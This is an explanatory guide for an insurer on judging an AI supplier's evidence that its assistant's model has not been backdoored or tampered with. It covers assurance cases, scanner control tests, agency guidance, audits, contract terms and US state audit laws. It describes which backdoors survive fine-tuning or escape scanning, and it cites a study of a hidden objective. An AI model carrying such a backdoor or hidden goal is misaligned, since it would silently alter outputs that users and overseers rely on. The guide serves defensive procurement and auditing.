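A warning system for models could work like CVE does for software. Each entry would give the hash of the affected weights, and a supplier's software would compare it with the hashes in the supplier's AI bills of materials. Without such a system, someone at the supplier has to keep checking the developer's announcements, the page the weights came from and the main databases. The insurer's security staff can do the same if the supplier has told them exactly which base model the assistant uses.

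## Judging a supplier's answers

Most of what the insurer knows about its assistant comes from the supplier, which has a commercial interest in sounding reassuring. Assurance is justified confidence that a claim is true. A persuasive salesperson can make a buyer confident, but that confidence is justified only if the buyer has evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false.

### Five grades of evidence

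Suppose the supplier claims that the assistant's weights have not changed since March. It could support this in five ways, from weakest to strongest:

| Grade | Example | What the insurer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | "We haven't changed the model" | The supplier's honesty, and its knowledge of what the host does |
| Document | A change log with no entries since March | That somebody records every change |
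| Result with its method | Monthly hashes of the weights, with the name of the server and of the person who ran the check | That the supplier reports the hashes truthfully |
| Result the buyer can reproduce | The prompts, settings and saved replies from March, for the insurer to compare with new replies | That any change too small for the test to detect is harmless |
| Independent test | A specialist whom the insurer chose hashes the files on the host's servers | The specialist's competence, and that the host really runs those files |

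An answer is worth little if a careless supplier would give the same one. Suppose half of all suppliers check their base models carefully. When a buyer asks whether they do, 95% of the careful suppliers say yes, and so do 90% of the careless ones. The chance that a supplier who says yes is careful is then

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 51%

which is hardly better than the 50% the insurer started with. Now suppose the insurer asks for a dated scan report that includes the hash of the scanned file, and that 80% of careful suppliers but only 5% of careless ones can send it within a week. The chance rises to 94% for a supplier that sends the report and falls to 17% for one that doesn't. The figures are invented, but the insurer can apply the same reasoning to any question by asking itself how easily a careless supplier could answer it.

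The grades rank evidence by how much the insurer has to take on trust, so a high grade doesn't make evidence relevant. An independent laboratory's test of the assistant's general knowledge would be less useful than an engineer's admission that nobody scanned the base model. The admission is a bare statement, but the supplier would have no reason to invent it.

### One claim as an assurance case

Engineers who build railways and nuclear plants often have to present a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to operate. An assurance case is the same kind of argument, made for any claim. It splits the claim into smaller ones, attaches evidence to each, and lists what would undermine them.

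The claim "we checked our base model for backdoors" describes an activity, and it would be true even if an engineer had only run a malware scanner for five minutes. The insurer would prefer to hear that the model has no backdoor, but no test can establish that. The supplier can support a claim between these two, such as that a named scanner found no sign of a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase in the base model the supplier used.

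| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier scanned the right file | The same hash in the scan report, the developer's signed list and the supplier's build records | The supplier scanned a compressed copy from somewhere else |
| The scanner works on models like this one | Published detection rates for models of similar size | The base model is five times larger than any in the tests |
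| The supplier ran the scanner correctly | Settings, logs and a successful control test | Nobody ran a control |
| The scanner raised no alarm | The full output, including any candidates that staff dismissed | An engineer dismissed an alarm without investigating it |
| Later work added no backdoor | A second check on the fine-tuned model | The supplier fine-tuned the model again after the check |

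For the control test, the supplier would plant a harmless backdoor in a spare copy of the model and run the scanner on that copy. If the scanner misses the planted backdoor, its clean result on the real model is weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

Small doubts in an assurance case add up quickly. If the insurer is 90% sure of each of the five smaller claims, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 59% sure that all five are true (0.9⁵). If the insurer puts the last claim at 50% because the supplier has not checked the fine-tuned model, the total drops to 33%. The insurer should ask about that claim first, since even certainty about the other four would raise the total only to 50%.

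Even a complete case does not cover backdoors triggered by a topic or a name, so the insurer would still need to run its tests with changed names.

### The eight agencies' questions

The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its guidance in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Seven agencies co-sealed it, from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The guidance includes ten "key questions", most of which a buyer can put directly to a supplier.

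Three of the ten questions concern data: where the training data comes from and how the supplier keeps it accurate and unbiased, how the supplier prevents tampering, and how it would limit the damage if the data leaked. Four concern the model, covering compromised files, hidden malware, unusual inputs and deliberate changes. The question on deliberate changes is "How do you ensure your model has not been maliciously modified?" One concerns how to avoid the risks of third parties' poor security, and the other two cover software and hardware.

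After each question, the agencies describe the risk and suggest ways to reduce it. For a modified model, these include choosing reputable sources, checking hashes and signatures, testing performance regularly, and keeping a register of approved versions. The agencies don't say how many of these measures a supplier needs or how well it must carry them out. They leave each organisation to set priorities based on its own risk assessment.

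A supplier's answer could match the guidance and still do little to reduce the risk of a backdoor. The agencies list fine-tuning, pruning and compression among the effective ways to reduce the risk of malicious changes. The insurer's supplier already fine-tunes the base model, so it could claim this protection without extra work. But in experiments by Iwahana and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning, pruning and compression left most of the backdoors working.

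The agencies are more cautious about security tools, saying their effectiveness "can be hard to verify". They advise users to assess the tools for themselves, which few insurers have the staff to do. They also warn that comparing new results with old ones is pointless if somebody has tampered with the old ones, so the insurer should keep its own copy of its acceptance results.

These questions are a good agenda for a first meeting. The insurer then has to ask what the supplier did, to which file, and with what result.

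### Schemes that check the company and schemes that check the model

Instead of answering in detail, a supplier may send a certificate or an audit report. Most of these concern how the company works, so the insurer needs to know whether anyone also examined the model.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes a catalogue of security measures called the AI Controls Matrix. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) explain how an auditor should check each measure. They apply to companies that distribute fine-tuned models, such as the insurer's supplier, as well as to the original developers. Several measures are relevant to integrity. A provider should compare its models' hashes at least once a year and after they change hands, verify signatures whenever it loads a model from storage, and scan model files at every handover. It should also assess how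 someone could attack each model, including by poisoning its data.

To check the scanning, an auditor reads the written procedure, reviews the tool's settings and reports, and confirms that the provider fixed any problems. To check the development process, the auditor picks a sample of models and verifies that each one went through adversarial testing before release. An auditor could do all of this without prompting a model. The Cloud Security Alliance also does not specify what kind of attack the scanner must find, so an ordinary malware scanner might be enough to pass.

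ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in December 2023, for how organisations manage AI. A certification body checks that the company has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes. It then visits yearly and repeats the full audit every three years. The certificate covers the management system, so a certified supplier could still unknowingly sell a backdoored model. The certificate may also cover only part of the company. The insurer should ask for the certificate's scope and for the "statement of applicability", in which the company lists the standard's controls and justifies any it left out.

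These schemes can also build on one another. Under the Alliance's guidelines, auditors should obtain existing reports, such as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate where there is one, and confirm that the reports cover training and deployment. A supplier's two certificates may therefore provide less independent evidence than they appear to.

US federal agencies buy AI under three memoranda the White House budget office issued in 2025. M-25-21 requires testing before an agency uses AI for "high-impact" purposes, such as decisions about benefits. An agency that can't see the model can test it by sending queries, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results. M-25-22, on purchasing, directs agencies to monitor what they buy, avoid dependence on one vendor, and get notice before a vendor adds new AI features. M-26-04, from December 2025, requires agencies buying language models to request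 documents such as a model card and an acceptable use policy. It stems from an executive order on political bias that directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. None of the three memoranda requires a search for backdoors.

| Scheme | Who does the checking | Company's processes | The model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-agency guidance | The buyer | Yes | Only if somebody runs the recommended tests |
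| AI Controls Matrix | An auditor, or the supplier in a self-assessment | Yes | Indirectly, through records of the supplier's tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | Yes | No |
| US federal rules | The agency that buys | Partly, through documents | For high-impact uses, at least by sending queries |

Evidence about processes still has some value. A supplier that checks every file on arrival is less likely to build on the wrong model, and one that restricts who can edit the training data is better protected against a dishonest employee. But the insurer should treat a certificate as evidence about the company and ask separately for test results on the model.

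### Questions for the insurer's supplier

The insurer could ask its supplier the following questions. The details in the strong answers are invented.

| Subject | Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model validation | Which model did you start from, and how did you test it for our use? | "A leading open-weight model with excellent benchmark scores" | "This version, with this hash. We ran the same claims before and after fine-tuning, and refusals of harmful requests fell from 95% to 81%." | The signature check, results for each version, and a temporary connection to the fine-tuned model |
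| Backdoor checks | What did you look for, and what could you have missed? | "Our security team scanned the model and found nothing" | "We scanned the base model for fixed trigger phrases and compared the finished model with it. We could have missed a developer's backdoor that responds to a topic." | Full scan output with hashes, the control test, and a list of people who can edit the sample claims or weights |
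| Updates | What can change without our consent? | "We improve the product continuously and announce major changes" | "Nothing in the recorded version, including the system prompt and filters. You get 30 days' notice and test results, and we keep the old version for a year." | The change log, the host's written agreement, and a demonstration of restoring an old version |
| Incidents | What would you tell us, how soon, and how would you find out? | "We comply with all applicable laws" | "We check for warnings every day and phone your named contact within a day of suspecting a problem. We keep logs for 13 months." | The list of reportable events, the log settings, and notes from the last practice exercise |

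The weak answer on incidents may be perfectly true, since a supplier can often comply with the law and tell its customers nothing.

In the strong answer on backdoors, the supplier admits that its method can miss some of them. The insurer should treat this admission as a good sign, because a supplier would have to understand the method to know what it misses.

Demonstrations often reveal more than documents. Asked during a meeting to restore the previous version of a model, a well-prepared supplier may take ten minutes, while another may discover that nobody kept a copy. It also helps the insurer to ask a salesperson and an engineer the same question and investigate any differences between their answers.

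### Contract terms

An answer in a sales meeting may not bind the supplier, so the insurer should attach the important answers to the contract. A supplier can truthfully promise that a model has no backdoors "to the best of its knowledge" without ever having looked for them. The insurer would do better to have the supplier promise that its own staff planted none, that it carried out the listed checks, and that it will disclose the results of any later checks.

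The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests that contracts could grant audit rights, restrict training on a customer's data, require continuity of service, and divide responsibility for security. Four sets of terms matter most to the insurer.

**Audit rights** are of little use unless the contract specifies what an auditor may see. The insurer should list the fine-tuned model, the scan output, the logs and the records of the sample claims. It should also be able to choose the auditor and order an extra audit after an incident or an unexplained change in its test results. The supplier can reasonably ask for confidentiality and a limit on routine audits, such as one a year.

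**Subcontractor duties** require the model's host to keep the supplier's promises too. Without them, the supplier could promise 30 days' notice of changes while the host remained free to compress the model without notice. Open-weight licences usually disclaim all warranties, and the base model's developer won't negotiate with every company that downloads its files, so the contract should make the supplier responsible for choosing and checking the base model.

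**Version control** means the contract includes the insurer's record of the exact version it accepted. Any difference from that version is then a breach unless it went through the agreed update process. The supplier should also have to keep earlier versions, since it can't restore one it has deleted.

**Exit terms** let the insurer leave without immediately losing the service. If a new assistant needs six weeks of acceptance testing, the old one should keep running for at least that long. The supplier will probably refuse to hand over its fine-tuned weights, which may be its most valuable property. It could instead deposit a copy with a third party, which would release it if the supplier went out of business. Since the base model is open-weight, another host could then run the assistant.

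The contract should also say what happens after a breach. If a backdoor affected 10,400 claims and handlers needed 20 minutes to reread each one, the review would take almost 3,500 hours, or about two years of work for one person. Many suppliers limit their liability to a year's fees, which may not cover the cost.

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to specify in writing the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply with the Act. It exempts tools and components offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models. As written, it therefore covers the developer of an open-weight model, although it is unclear how that developer could sign an agreement with every company that builds on its files. The duty seems to start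 in December 2027 with the other high-risk rules. The insurer's assistant is probably not high-risk, and Article 25(4) protects a system's provider rather than its customer, but the insurer can use similar wording in its own contract.

### Buyers without bargaining power

A large supplier may offer a small insurer only its standard terms. The insurer can still send its questions to that supplier and two competitors before signing, while they all want the sale. If one of them already offers every customer fixed versions and 30 days' notice of updates, choosing it will be easier than getting another supplier to change its contract.

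The insurer may also be able to cite the law. In the EU, DORA requires contracts for critical or important functions to include rights of access, inspection and audit, and a transition period when the contract ends. A supplier that wants financial customers eventually has to accept such terms, even from small ones. EU rules also allow financial companies to pool their audits. If an audit costs $40,000, ten insurers that use the same assistant could pay $4,000 each, and the supplier would find it harder to refuse the group than a single insurer.

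The insurer can get some evidence without the supplier's cooperation, such as results from its own repeated tests and any official evaluation of the base model. A small buyer could adapt its contract wording from the model clauses for public buyers of AI, which an expert group published with the European Commission's support. The clauses include a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk.

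If the answers remain weak, the insurer can rely less on the assistant. It might use the summaries only for claims below $2,000, have handlers read every file in full before refusing a claim, and pay by the month so it can leave quickly. These steps would limit the damage from a backdoor even if nobody found it.

### Mandatory outside audits

Governments could spare buyers some of this work by requiring developers to hire outside auditors. In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to do so, through SB 315. Most of the law's duties fall on "large frontier developers", which according to Cooley (2026) have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 operations. Every year, these developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The duty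 begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets conditions for the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the audit fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, though the developer may require it to read them on site and forbid copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

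California has regulated AI auditors without requiring any new audits. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires the state to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in AI risks, but it explicitly does not require any company to undergo an audit.

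The main argument for compulsory audits is that developers otherwise assess their own work. California and New York make large developers publish safety frameworks, but neither state requires an outsider to verify that developers follow them. Under the five grades, a framework is only a document. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but that it was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had a strong influence. The White House accord of September 2026 asks companies to use external auditors, but CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026) describes it as voluntary and nonbinding. Another argument for compulsory audits is that one published audit could serve thousands of customers, few of whom could negotiate the same access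 themselves.

Industry groups object to the cost, especially if each state sets different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of what an audit costs. CCIA also worries about startups, but few startups have $500 million in revenue. Regulating auditors costs public money as well. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier draft of the bill would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year.

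The objection about competence is stronger. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), CCIA has argued that no credible system of independent AI auditors exists yet. Illinois requires auditors to have worked with experts in frontier-model safety and to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but the profession has had little time to agree on standards for AI audits. California's registry will not test applicants' ability in advance. They will list their certifications, describe their services in up to 500 words and submit their procedures. The registry may also open a year after the first Illinois audits begin. A legal requirement would give firms a reason to train specialists, so the shortage is a better argument for starting gradually than for having no audits.

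Developers fear that auditors will leak trade secrets or security details, which is why Illinois lets developers restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions could make it difficult for auditors to test anything. The Illinois text grants access to "materials" and doesn't mention the model. In Anthropic's auditing game, the only team without the weights and training data was also the only one that failed to find the hidden objective. California partly addresses the problem by requiring a registered auditor's report to describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. The insurer could put the same requirement in its own audit clause.

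Congress may still change these rules. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. On 19 November, one of its sponsors published an outline that would preserve stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

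Compulsory audits would help the insurer only indirectly. Its supplier is almost certainly too small for the Illinois law to cover. The audits also concern catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass without anyone looking for a backdoor that alters claims summaries. However, the framework must cover how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification, which is relevant to integrity. If the law covers the developer of the insurer's base model, then from 2028 the insurer can read the published report to see what the auditor examined and what the developer redacted.
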